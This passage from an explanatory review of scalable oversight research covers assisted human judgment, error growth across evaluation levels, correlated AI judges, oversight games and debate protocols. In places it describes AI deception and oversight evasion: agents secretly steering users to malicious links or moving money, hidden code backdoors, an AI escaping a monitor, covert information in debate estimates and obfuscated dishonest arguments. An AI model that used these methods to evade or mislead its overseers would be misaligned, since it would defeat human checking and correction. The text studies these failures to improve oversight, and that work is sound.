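*NexusSum* (Kim and Kim, 2025) reports a much larger advantage for splitting the text. The system rewrites dialogue as prose, summarizes the text in pieces and then shortens the result step by step. On a standard set of novels it scored 70.7 for similarity to human-written summaries, while the same underlying model scored 46.4 in one pass. However, Kim and Kim took the one-pass score from earlier work, and similarity to a reference summary is a poor measure of whether each claim is true.

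Reading the whole book at once doesn't guarantee an accurate summary either. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) tested models on book-length texts and found faithfulness scores between 0.151 and 0.674, far lower than on short texts. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) compared summaries that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote from the full text with summaries they wrote from memory. The summaries from the full text were usually better, but for *Hamlet*, *Ulysses* and a few other classics, the ones from memory often were. Wu and colleagues had already seen a model rely on memory in 2021, when they renamed many characters in a Harry Potter book and the model still changed "you-know-who" back to Voldemort. Famous books are therefore a poor test of whether a method can summarize from the text itself. Current models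 also still have difficulty with *LongNovel* (2026), which tests whether they can detect errors in summaries of up to 100,000 tokens of fiction.

Wu and colleagues had also asked whether a model could learn to divide a task itself. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) let a model examine a long text with code, choose which pieces to work on and call itself on each. The method handled inputs more than ten times longer than the model's context window. On four long-text tasks with GPT-5, it outperformed the common approach, repeatedly condensing the text, by a median of 26%. Such a model could go back to chapter 1 when an unfamiliar character turns up in chapter 20, which a fixed tree does not allow. But the tree would differ for every book, so a person checking the model's work would lack the regular structure that let OpenAI's labelers trace a claim to the page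 it came from.

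## Experiments on whether helpers improve human judgment

Recursive reward modeling only works if people judge better with a helper's report than without one. A report can also mislead them, so its effect depends on how often the helper is right. Suppose the helper is right in a share a of cases. Its report raises people's accuracy by g points in those cases and lowers it by l points in the rest. Overall accuracy then changes by

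change = a × g − (1 − a) × l

Suppose a helper's report adds 10 points to people's scores when the helper is right and subtracts 20 when it is wrong. If the helper is right 90% of the time, people gain 7 points on average (9 − 2). If it is right 60% of the time, they lose 2 (6 − 8). The same kind of report can therefore help on easy cases and do harm on hard ones, where people most need help.

The trials from 2022 and 2024 are dated because their models are several generations old. They mostly counted the flaws people found instead of measuring how accurate their verdicts were.

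### Critiques of summaries (2022)

Saunders and colleagues trained language models to criticize short summaries, each covering one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. Labelers wrote down every flaw they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, while others saw eight critiques from the model, sorted by the model's estimate of their helpfulness, and could adopt any of them with a click. A model had written some of the summaries, and people had written the rest, either honestly or with a deliberately hidden flaw.

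Labelers with help found about 50% more flaws in roughly the same time. On the model's own summaries, labelers without help found something to criticize in 54% of cases and gave an average rating of 5.6 out of 7. With help, they found something in 78% of cases, and the average rating fell to 4.9. Most of the additional flaws were minor, but labelers also found more major and critical ones.

The labelers edited only 15% of the critiques they adopted, so they might simply have accepted whatever the model wrote. To test this, Saunders and colleagues asked the people who had written the misleading summaries which of the reported flaws were real. The writers accepted 71% of the flaws reported with help and 73% of those reported without it, so help did not make labelers noticeably more gullible. Labelers found the hidden flaw 45% of the time when they had eight critiques to help them and 27% of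 the time without help.

Part of the gain may be due to careless labelers. The model learned to write critiques from the same pool of people it later assisted, and Leike suggested in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that these labelers might not have been very careful. If so, the helper mostly did work that people could have done alone with more effort. That is useful in practice, but it is little evidence of whether helpers improve judgment on tasks that are beyond people however hard they try.

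### Flaws a model detects but does not report

A helper can improve a person's verdict only through the output the person sees. Saunders and colleagues therefore compared how well their model detects whether a summary has a flaw with how well it describes the flaw so that a person agrees. They trained one model on both tasks, so whatever it uses to detect a flaw should also be available when it writes a critique.

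Suppose the model marks 80 out of 100 flawed summaries as flawed, but its critiques convince people about only 65 of them. In the other 15, the model detects flaws but doesn't get them across to people. The experiments used a more careful comparison and found a gap of this kind. Larger models wrote better critiques of their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to criticize, but the gap between detecting and describing flaws did not clearly shrink as models grew.

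OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) called closing the gap an important priority, particularly for supervising models that might try to hide information. Leike found the gap "surprisingly small" and reported that his team had struggled to reproduce it cleanly in toy tasks or on code, but he was still worried that it did not shrink with model size. Because people's labels served as the standard for whether a summary was flawed, the measurement also could not count flaws that the model might detect but that people would never recognize.

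### Critiques of code (2024)

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) studied critiques of computer programs instead of summaries. Its critic, CriticGPT, was a model of the GPT-4 family trained by reward modeling. Contractors planted subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and these rankings trained the reward model. Knowing where the bug was made it easier for contractors to agree on which critique was better. In an evaluation graph, CriticGPT would be a level 1 helper whose judges had a description of the planted bug.

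The researchers compared CriticGPT with reviewers from the pool of contractors who rated ChatGPT's answers. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, spent a median of about fifty minutes on each review, and could run the code and consult reference manuals. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both found far more of the planted bugs than the reviewers did. Raters preferred the models' critiques to the reviewers' more than 80% of the time on planted bugs and 63% of the time on naturally occurring ones. McAleese and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the reviewers writing fewer comments, and secondarily to gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries.

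The critic also reported bugs that did not exist and complained about trivia, much more often than people did. The two effects are linked, since a longer list of complaints is more likely to include both a real bug and a false one. The researchers made this tradeoff adjustable. Their software generated 28 critiques of each program and picked the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + k × number of passages criticized

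A larger k favors longer critiques, which catch more bugs but also raise more false alarms. The researchers did not know which k would produce the best training data. They considered it too expensive to test, because each setting would have needed its own set of human feedback and a model trained on it.

Reviewers who started from the critic's comments wrote much more thorough reviews than reviewers working alone. Their reviews were about as thorough as the critic's own, with fewer false alarms. They often deleted the critic's comments but less often added their own. This is a mixed result for an evaluation graph, because the critic clearly improved the reviews, but reviewers mainly filtered its comments, so a bug it missed would usually stay missed.

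The critic also did well outside code. McAleese and colleagues ran it on ChatGPT training data that a first reviewer had rated "flawless", most of which was not code. When the critic raised a problem, a person who saw the critique substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. Second reviewers who saw no critique did so for only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison is not quite fair, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic had raised a problem.

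### Judging critiques of critiques

A critique may be too hard to check. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested whether judging critiques is easier than writing them, and whether this also holds at higher levels of critique. They gave multiple-choice questions from Chinese examinations to 32 university graduates, most of whom had experience labeling data. At the first stage, a person answered a question. At the second, another person saw two such answers with their reasoning, criticized them and gave a new answer. At the third, a person saw the two answers and two critiques of them, and gave another answer.

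People became more accurate at every stage. But a verdict at the third stage uses the work of five people, so Wen and colleagues also took majority votes among earlier-stage judgments that required about the same total effort. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 64 questions per test:

| Test | Answering alone | Judging two answers | Judging two critiques | Vote among judges of answers, equal effort |
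|---|---|---|---|---|
| College English | 49.1 | 58.1 | 60.9 | 60.8 |
| School mathematics | 66.3 | 82.5 | 90.6 | 86.6 |
| School Chinese | 71.6 | 78.7 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0 | 75.0 | 79.7 | 77.1 |
| Civil service exam | 69.7 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 84.9 |

Wen and colleagues conclude that criticizing a critique is easier than criticizing an answer. The time measurements mostly support this. People judged critiques faster than answers on four of the five tests, by up to 3.7 minutes on school Chinese, but slightly more slowly on mathematics. The accuracy figures are weaker evidence. One question is worth about 1.6 points, so judging critiques beat the equal-effort vote by fewer than two questions on every test except mathematics. Asking more people to judge the answers would have done almost as well on those tests.

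On two of the tests, the researchers added a fourth stage in which people judged critiques of critiques. Accuracy reached 67.2% in English and 93.8% in mathematics, compared with 63.3% and 91.2% for the best equal-effort votes, so the extra stage again added two or three correct answers.

The test closer to recursive reward modeling had people judge the work of AI models that were better at the questions than they were. Two sizes of the language model Qwen2.5 produced the answers, the critiques and the critiques of critiques, and a person gave the final answer:

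| Test and model | Person alone | Judging AI answers | Judging AI critiques | Judging AI critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, smaller model | 43.8 | 53.1 | 56.3 | 54.7 |
| Mathematics, larger model | 43.8 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 65.6 |
| English, smaller model | 34.4 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| English, larger model | 34.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 | 71.9 |

Most of the improvement came from seeing the AI's answers. Critiques added a little in three of the four rows, and adding critiques of those critiques lowered accuracy in three of the four. Averaged over the rows, people scored 62.1% with the answers, 64.5% with critiques and 64.1% with critiques of critiques. They usually did better than the AI output they were judging, but their average lead fell from about 5 points with answers or critiques to about 2 with critiques of critiques.

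Models that judged model-written answers mostly failed to improve on them. The mid-sized Qwen2.5-14B did make slow progress up the stages on hard questions, but its accuracy depended heavily on the answers it was given. It was right 98.4% of the time when both answers were correct, 55.5% when one was correct, and 1.1% when both were wrong. The pattern was the same at the higher stages. An AI critic of this kind passes on mistakes that both answers share, so adding more critics would not remove those mistakes.

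The chain also differs from an evaluation graph in that everyone answers the same question and can see all the earlier work, whereas a helper in Leike's chip example reports on one property, such as heat. The experiment therefore provides some evidence about adding levels, but none about dividing an evaluation into parts.

### Showing people evidence or verdicts

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) studied what a helper should put in its report. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, they asked people to check the accuracy of sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. Careful human raters had already settled the correct verdicts for all 1,918 sentences in the set. The helper split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, chose quotations as evidence, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict.

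The helper alone was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and a majority vote among people working alone was right on 80.6%. The researchers ran the helper 50 times on each sentence and used agreement among the runs to measure its confidence. On the 280 sentences with agreement of 62% or less, the human vote was more accurate than the helper, at 71.3% to 60.5%. Giving people only those sentences and accepting the helper's verdict on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

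The team then showed different parts of the helper's report to different groups, with about 72 people in each of ten groups. On the 280 hard sentences, people working alone were right 69.3% of the time. People who saw the search results and selected quotations, without the helper's reasoning or verdict, were right 73.3% of the time. No other version of the report made a statistically significant difference.

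The formula at the start of this section gives the reason. The full report, with reasoning and verdicts, gave people the highest accuracy when the helper was right, about 84% to 86%, but made them significantly less accurate than people working alone when the helper was wrong. The quotations raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the helper was right, and people who saw them did no worse than people working alone when it was wrong. Another group saw two full reports arguing for opposite verdicts, a one-round form of debate. This group relied less on the helper's mistakes but gained nothing when the helper was right.

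Ou and Lapata's result for book summaries supported the same conclusion. A helper that evaluates a chip's heat should pass its measurements up the tree along with its conclusion that the chip stays cool.

When the human raters saw evidence, the combination of people and helper reached 91.3% on the full set of sentences, compared with 89.3% in an earlier round. Part of that gain may come from practice, because some of the raters had taken part before. In a later round, the more experienced raters reached 82.7% alone, up from 75.1%, and the combination reached 90.3% with unassisted raters. Evidence no longer helped these raters significantly, and the full report with the helper's confidence lowered their accuracy. Jain and colleagues call the benefit of combining people and AI a "moving target". Users of an evaluation graph would have to retest periodically whether a helper still helps.

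### A division that lost the question

Rishub Jain, a lead author of that trial, also led two 2026 studies that tested assistance on many kinds of task. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) tested a method called subtask delegation. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini split a question into subtasks, answered each one and rated its confidence in each answer. People had to answer the subtasks where its confidence was below 0.8 and could override its other answers. GPT-5-mini then combined the answers into a final one.

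Xu and colleagues used 122 test questions on which the model was least confident. The counts of correct answers, with people's answers settled by majority vote, were:

| Kind of question | Questions | People alone | Subtask delegation | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts found by web search | 20 | 9 | 11 | 6 |
| Reading long stories | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Very hard academic questions | 11 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
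| Reasoning puzzles | 46 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Detecting deception | 17 | 9 | 0 | 14 |
| All | 122 | 43 | 36 | 46 |

Dividing the question worked best for factual questions that required several separate lookups, such as finding a politician who fits two different clues. Each lookup could be its own subtask, and people could do the ones the model was unsure about. Dividing the question also worked for long stories, but the model sent people almost none of those subtasks, so the gain came from the model's own reading. The gains are small in absolute terms, since 10 percentage points on the factual questions is 2 questions out of 20.

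In the deception tasks, people read a conversation or a record of an AI agent's actions and said whether the AI's behavior was suspicious. In one, an AI tutor secretly tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. GPT-5-mini split the task into ten subtasks on gardening topics, including weeds, groundcover and keeping cats away. In another, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorized account. The fourteen subtasks covered spreadsheet columns and payment checks, and none was about whether the agent was acting suspiciously. The model was confident about all fourteen, so people weren't required to answer any of them.

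Guessing yes or no would have gotten about half of the 17 deception questions right, so a score of zero suggests that the final answers did not address the question at all. Correct answers to every subtask would not have changed this, because the model had split up the topic of the conversation and left out what the person was supposed to judge.

This is an extreme case of the danger Leike and colleagues described when they said an evaluation must be divided exhaustively. In their scheme, the user would name "is it deceiving anyone?" as a criterion, and a helper would report on it. Here, a model divided the evaluation without being told to preserve its purpose. Xu and colleagues suggest instructing the model to ask evaluative questions, such as whether the assistant's behavior in each part of the conversation fits its stated goal. Another option is to show people the whole conversation with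 suspicious passages highlighted, which would keep the context that the subtasks removed.

On the deception tasks, GPT-5-mini's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. If people review only the answers the model is unsure about, they will not see the ones it gets wrong with high confidence.

### Assistance that copies the helper's mistakes

In a follow-up study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of help on 3,957 questions about AI safety, which 416 raters answered in July and August 2026. The questions included spotting deception, unsafe plans for robots, and biased answers. One kind of help showed people three candidate answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet in random order, each with a short reason. The other was a revised version of subtask delegation, in which Gemini had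 to state the overall objective and explain how each subtask served it.

Groups of three raters working alone were right on 62.5% of the questions by plurality vote. They were right on 61.7% with the candidate answers and 64.5% with subtask delegation. These small changes hide large opposite effects. The formula above shows them for the candidate answers, since Sonnet alone was right on 65.3% of the questions:

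0.653 × 7.3 − 0.347 × 16.1 = −0.8

Raters gained 7.3 points where Sonnet was right and lost 16.1 where it was wrong. With subtask delegation, they gained 11.5 points where Gemini was right and lost 14.4 where it was wrong. The average rose by 2 points because the gain was larger and the loss smaller.

The losses matter more for training than the averages suggest. On 12.7% of all the questions, people working alone were right and Sonnet was wrong, so their judgment could correct the model. With the candidate answers, that share fell to about 7%. A reward model trained on these verdicts would learn more of Sonnet's mistakes than one trained on the verdicts of people working alone. On descriptions of unsafe robot plans, raters were 89.7% accurate alone, 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with subtask delegation.

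When Sonnet's first choice was wrong but another candidate was right, raters who picked a listed candidate seldom chose the right one. On a set of questions about lying AI systems, they chose it only 11% of the time. In the subtask version, on questions about different cultures, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, so people mostly reviewed its answers. Earlier, Xu and colleagues had found that 61% of people adopted the model's suggestion even when it was wrong.

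Shi and colleagues collected each condition in a separate study and cannot show that they assigned raters at random, so some of the differences between conditions may come from who took part. The assistants also had no web search, which probably hurt them on factual questions. But the same thing happened with two models and two kinds of help, and the results fit Jain and colleagues' finding about verdicts. Shi and colleagues recommend testing help that shows evidence, and asking people for their own judgment before they see advice.

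### A tree of small choices

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* tests a way of dividing a task that helps people say what they want before the work starts, rather than judge the finished work. A user describes the website they want in one sentence. An AI agent breaks the request into a tree of decisions, such as how to display items or what rules apply to accounts, and asks the user to choose from or rank a few options at each leaf. The user can also answer "don't care" or "don't know". After each leaf, the agent records the preference and revises the rest of the tree. A model then writes a full specification from the recorded preferences.

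The researchers based 37 test cases on real websites. For each, a language model wrote a detailed specification that stood for what the user really wanted. The score was the share of its requirements that the new specification met:

| Model writing the specification | Coding tool without questions | Ordinary conversation | Tree of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
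| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

The paper's headline 54% improvement is the tree's gain over ordinary conversation on Gemini, the weakest result in the table. The tree's advantage over the coding tool without any questions was 19% on Gemini and under 4% on Claude. Claude also built websites from the specifications, and the share of requirements the websites met rose from 0.338 to 0.656.

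In the main experiments, a language model, DeepSeek-R1, played the user, and another language model scored the results. The researchers checked the simulated user against real interactions and ran a smaller test with people. Even so, the results mostly measure how well the questions extract preferences from a model that already has the full specification in its instructions. A real user may not have settled preferences about half of these points until someone asks. The leaves still suit people well, because each one is a question about the user's preferences, which only the user can answer.

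### What the trials have not covered

Most of these trials added one helper to one judgment. Wen and colleagues went further up the tree but did not train any model on the verdicts. McAleese and colleagues write that critique is only the first step of recursive reward modeling and that they do not know when a second step would be appropriate. No researchers in these trials trained a helper on verdicts that people had reached with another helper's report, as happens at level 2 of an evaluation graph.

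Better verdicts are also only a means to better agents. McAleese and colleagues say the ideal test would be to train code-writing models on feedback from reviewers with and without a critic, then compare the code. They considered that too expensive and assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better models. They note that this assumption could fail if a critic removes some human biases but introduces consistent ones of its own, which training would then exploit.

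Scoring people's verdicts requires tasks with known answers, which usually means tasks that some expert can check. OpenAI acknowledged in 2022 that summarizing short texts is not a hard task for people. The 2026 studies gave the more difficult questions to paid online raters, and Xu and colleagues note that specialists might have done very differently on the science questions. None of the trials covers a task like the chip design, where even specialists need help to judge the result.

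## How errors grow or shrink across levels

A helper's reports influence the judgments used to train the next agent, so a mistake at one level of an evaluation graph can affect every level above it. Leike and colleagues call it an important open question whether a narrow helper's mistakes lead to larger mistakes in the agent above it, or whether training can correct itself and reduce them.

### What the induction has to show

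The comparison between recursive reward modeling and a proof by induction holds only if the base case is sound and the inductive step works at every level. The base case is the leaf tasks, and the step is that people with trustworthy helpers can train a trustworthy agent one level up.

No agent is right every time, so "trustworthy" has to mean an error rate within a set limit, such as 4% of outputs. The inductive step must then show that helpers within that limit produce an agent within the same limit. If helpers with a 4% error rate produce an agent with a 5% error rate, the next agent might reach 6%, and after enough levels the guarantee is worthless.

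The step also has to account for any errors introduced between one level's reports and the next level's. A person may reach a wrong verdict from correct reports, the reward model may mispredict people's verdicts, and training may stop before the agent does what the reward model favors. The guarantee also has to hold for the outputs the agent produces after training, which may be very different from the ones people judged at the start.

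*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) points out that even correct verdicts may not be enough, because the agent can choose among many sets of true statements that lead the judge to the same verdict. The paper analyzes a debate in which one side estimates a long series of probabilities and the other can challenge any estimate. The first debater can tilt its estimates slightly to pass on information about an unrelated matter. Small tilts don't change who wins, but the information they carry can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. A consistency check across rounds limits this but gives the judge more work.

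In the phone chip's graph, a heat helper might lead people to the right verdict on every chip while always choosing measurements that make one supplier's cooling parts look good. The user would then think well of that supplier, which could affect a later verdict on something else. An inductive argument based only on how often verdicts are right would not account for this influence.

### A simple model

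An invented model shows when the step works. Let e(k) be the share of outputs that agents at level k get wrong:

e(1) = ε

e(k) = ε + c × e(k−1)

Here ε is an agent's error rate when every report below it is correct, and c is the average increase in its error rate per unit of error rate one level down. Suppose people judge a heat report using three lower reports, and a wrong report misleads them one time in four. Then c is about 3 × 1/4, or 0.75. Adding helpers raises c, and noticing more of the wrong reports lowers it. With three helpers, c stays below 1 only if wrong reports mislead people less than one time in three.

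With ε at 2%, the share of wrong outputs is:

| Level | c = 0.5 | c = 1 | c = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 3.0% | 4.0% | 5.0% |
| 3 | 3.5% | 6.0% | 9.5% |
| 4 | 3.8% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| 5 | 3.9% | 10.0% | 26.4% |

When c is below 1, the error never exceeds ε / (1 − c), which is 4% for ε = 2% and c = 0.5. The induction works because this bound carries over from each level to the next. If the helpers are wrong 4% of the time, the agent above them is wrong 2% + 0.5 × 4% = 4% of the time. When c is 1 or more, no such bound exists, and the error grows with every added level.

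The trials of assisted judgment give a rough idea of c for a single helper. With the candidate answers that Shi and colleagues tested, raters scored 7.3 points higher where the model was right and 16.1 points lower where it was wrong. If both effects applied equally to all the questions, getting a wrong report instead of a right one would lower scores by about 23 points, so c would be about 0.23. Five such helpers would push c above 1. The quotations that Jain and colleagues tested added 8 points with no offsetting loss, so c was around 0.08. The content of a helper's report may therefore matter more than the number of helpers.

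These figures come from single judgments, without training on the verdicts. Training could raise c, because an agent may seek out the errors that people miss. A user could measure c in a working graph by replacing a random sample of correct reports with wrong ones, much as in Leike's trials with planted flaws, and counting how many verdicts change.

### Reports that share a mistake

The model says how often reports are wrong, but it also matters whether they are wrong at the same time. Suppose three helpers each predict whether a phone chip will overheat, each is wrong 10% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong only when at least two of them are:

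3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

If all three instead rely on one shared power table that is wrong 10% of the time, and add no errors of their own, the majority is also wrong 10% of the time. The user may take the three matching reports for strong confirmation, though they all depend on the same table. If about half of each helper's errors come from the table and half are its own, the majority is wrong about 5.7% of the time.

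Sharing a helper saves human effort but makes errors less independent. Even helpers that share no node can make the same mistakes if they all run on the same model or on similar ones.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often AI judges are wrong together. Among ten judges, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, where 0 means that they err independently and 1 that they always err together. The ten judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. A standard formula for n equally correlated votes gives the same figure:

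n / (1 + (n − 1) × 0.21) = 10 / 2.89 = 3.5

At a correlation of 0.21, the effective number of independent judges approaches 1 / 0.21, or about 4.8, as the number of judges n grows.

The dependence between judges' errors was even stronger among the highly accurate frontier models that Hossain and colleagues tested, including models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found substantially higher correlation among more accurate models, and among models with the same developer or base architecture. A user who picks the most accurate models as helpers would therefore tend to pick ones that fail together.

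Voting can be less accurate than relying on the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so correct answers were often outvoted. A person who can look up the law might still pick out a correct minority answer, but only if the helpers pass on their evidence as well as their votes.

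Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate the judges' accuracy and find the mistakes they share. In an evaluation graph, direct human judgments of leaf tasks could supply such examples for the lowest helpers. For helpers higher up, producing trusted examples would require fully checking everything below them.

### Repeated oversight as a series of games

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to put numbers on a related process, in which a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then oversees a still stronger one. They treated each step as a game between a Guard, which does the overseeing, and a Houdini, which tries to get past it. Language models played both roles in four games:

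- **Mafia.** Five villagers try to work out, through discussion and votes, which player is secretly eliminating them.
- **Debate.** The two debaters are the Houdinis and the judge is the Guard.
- **Backdoor Code.** One model hides a malfunction in a program that still passes its tests, and another inspects the program.
- **Wargames.** An AI system at a fictional company tries to escape over five simulated months while a monitor tries to stop it. A third model narrates and decides the outcome.

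Each model received two Elo ratings per game, one as Guard (G) and one as Houdini (H). The chance that the Guard wins follows from the difference:

P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G) / 400))

Engels and colleagues then plotted these ratings against each model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between chatbots' answers. They assumed that a model's skill in a game stays flat until the model is able enough to play, then rises in a straight line with general ability, and flattens again once the model plays as well as the game allows.

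For oversight in several steps, they divided the gap in ability between the first Guard and the strongest Houdini into equal parts. Every step has to succeed, so they multiplied the chances:

P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × ... × pₙ

More steps make each gap smaller but add chances to fail. As an example, suppose that the strongest model is 800 points above the first Guard in general ability, and that skill in both roles rises point for point with ability. The formula gives these chances of success, depending on whether the game favors the Guard when both players are equally able:

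| Steps | Guard favored by 400 points | Even game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 25% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 33% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 27% | 0.03% |

With four steps, each Houdini is 200 points more able than its Guard, but the game gives the Guard a 400-point advantage. The Guard is therefore 200 points ahead and wins each step 76% of the time, which gives it a 33% chance of winning all four. In the even game, the Guard is behind at every step, and adding steps lowers the chance of winning them all, so a single step is best, as Engels and colleagues prove.

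The result quantifies Leike and colleagues' assumption that judging is easier than producing. Working upward in steps helps only if the overseer would usually beat an opponent of equal ability, and it helps more as the overall gap in ability grows.

In their own four games, Engels and colleagues estimated the success rate for a total gap of 400 points, using the best number of steps:

| Game | Estimated success |
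|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The rate for Debate looks much better than it is, since a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time. The other three are only a little above the 9% a Guard would achieve in one step of an even game. All the rates fall further as the stronger model's advantage grows.

In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, the Guard gained more from extra ability than the Houdini, so the best number of steps grew with the gap between them. In Backdoor Code the Houdini gained more, and two steps were best only for a middle range of gaps. More capable models were more likely to write backdoors that worked, but they didn't hide them any better.

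Engels and colleagues simulated only single steps and calculated the rest, and they warn that real steps may depend on each other in ways that enlarge or reduce errors. Multiplying the chances also assumes that nobody higher up can notice a failure lower down, which is roughly the c = 1 column of the simple model. In recursive reward modeling, a person takes part in every judgment and might notice such a failure. The helpers also have narrower tasks than the agent they help to judge, while a Guard in their setup faces a stronger opponent in the whole game.

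### Flaws that nobody can locate

Each error discussed so far has been in a particular place where a careful enough check would find it. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes errors that are much harder to locate. In its experiments, people debated questions, including physics problems, in front of human judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that both debaters knew was wrong somewhere, though neither could say where. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

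A simple illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes that is extremely hard to factor. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors smaller than itself, and supports this with two subclaims, one that there are none below some number X and one that there are none above X. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, so at least one subclaim is false, but the honest debater can't tell which without knowing something about the factors. If the judge picks one subclaim, the dishonest debater splits it again in the same way. Whichever branch the judge follows, the final claim is almost certainly true.

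Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would cause trouble in practice, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments of this form. The physics arguments were harder to tell from honest ones. To build one, a debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and about 50% likely if the answer is wrong, then argues that the subclaim supports the answer. After doing this many times, the debater is either defending a true answer or has collected enough false premises to support a false one.

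Honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step. Barnes and Christiano laid out two honest physics arguments as trees, which had 20 to 30 nodes even with large parts unexpanded. The judge would often have needed to be at least 99% sure of a single step to side with the honest debater, and Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably unreasonable.

They conclude that people can trust an argument only if a random search would probably find a flaw in it if it were wrong. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and the judge can check 20 of them, chosen at random. If one bad step is enough to ruin the conclusion, the judge has a 2% chance of finding it. If the conclusion fails only when at least 100 steps are bad, the judge finds a bad step at least 88% of the time. A judge who can check all 1,000 steps doesn't need a debate, since both sides could write out their full arguments for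 a checker to read.

In the simple model, c is about 1,000 for an argument that needs all of its 1,000 steps. Even if each step has a 99.9% chance of being correct, the conclusion is wrong 63% of the time.

In an evaluation graph, a helper that criticizes a chip design may have seen enough failed chips to recognize that this one won't work, without being able to point to the fault. If it reports only that there is a flaw somewhere, the user has nothing to check, and a mistaken helper could say the same about a good chip. The user will pass some flawed designs by ignoring such reports, or reject some good ones by accepting them.

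Leike wrote in a forum comment that there had never been a good reason to believe that amplification, debate or recursive reward modeling would scale indefinitely. But he didn't expect obfuscated arguments to be a big obstacle on tasks such as alignment research for a while. Christiano agreed that amplification and debate were unlikely to scale indefinitely without major conceptual progress, but saw little sign that obfuscated arguments were a practical problem for aligning modestly superhuman systems.

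The simple model partly supports them. Even with c at 1.5, the error is 5% at level 2 and 9.5% at level 3, which may be tolerable for work that people would also check in other ways. But this gives up the inductive guarantee for every level. The method works only for the first few, and the user has to know when to stop.

### Betting against an estimate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a more technical answer, changing the rules of debate so that the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. One AI system, the prover, makes a claim and splits it into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only states how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover then picks one subclaim to examine further and bets that the estimator's figure for it is too high, too low or about right. This repeats until the last round, when a person judges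 a small question directly. The prover gains if it was right about the direction of an error, with a larger gain for a larger error, and loses if it was wrong about the direction.

Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false, which is correct on average. To gain, the prover would have to name a subclaim whose estimate is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, but it knows no more than the estimator does. This uncertainty, which protected the dishonest side under the older rules, now protects the estimator.

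Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two things about this game:

- An honest prover can always win if it knows the answers to its own subclaims and its argument is stable.
- Against a dishonest prover, there is an estimator that wins on average without using vastly more computation than the prover, whether or not the argument is stable.

Stability limits how much a conclusion depends on any one subclaim. If each subclaim's chance of being wrong is at most δ, the conclusion's chance of being wrong can be at most ρ × δ. ρ has the same role as c in the simple model, except that it covers the worst case. In the paper's example, two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those studies would have to be flawed before the majority flipped, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion needs all ten of its subclaims, ρ is 10.

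Unlike c, ρ doesn't have to be below 1. A larger ρ weakens the training signal but doesn't make it wrong. With d rounds, detecting the signal takes on the order of ρ^d debates, or about 256 for four rounds with a ρ of 4. If the estimator instead challenged one of ten subclaims at random in each round, it would take about 10,000 debates.

When a true claim has no stable argument, the protocol rejects it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, since the protocol can't tell an unstable argument from a dishonest one. Mathematical proofs are an obvious example of unstable arguments, because one wrong step invalidates the whole proof. The researchers suggest that a future protocol could require machine-checked Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims and use debate for conclusions that draw on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

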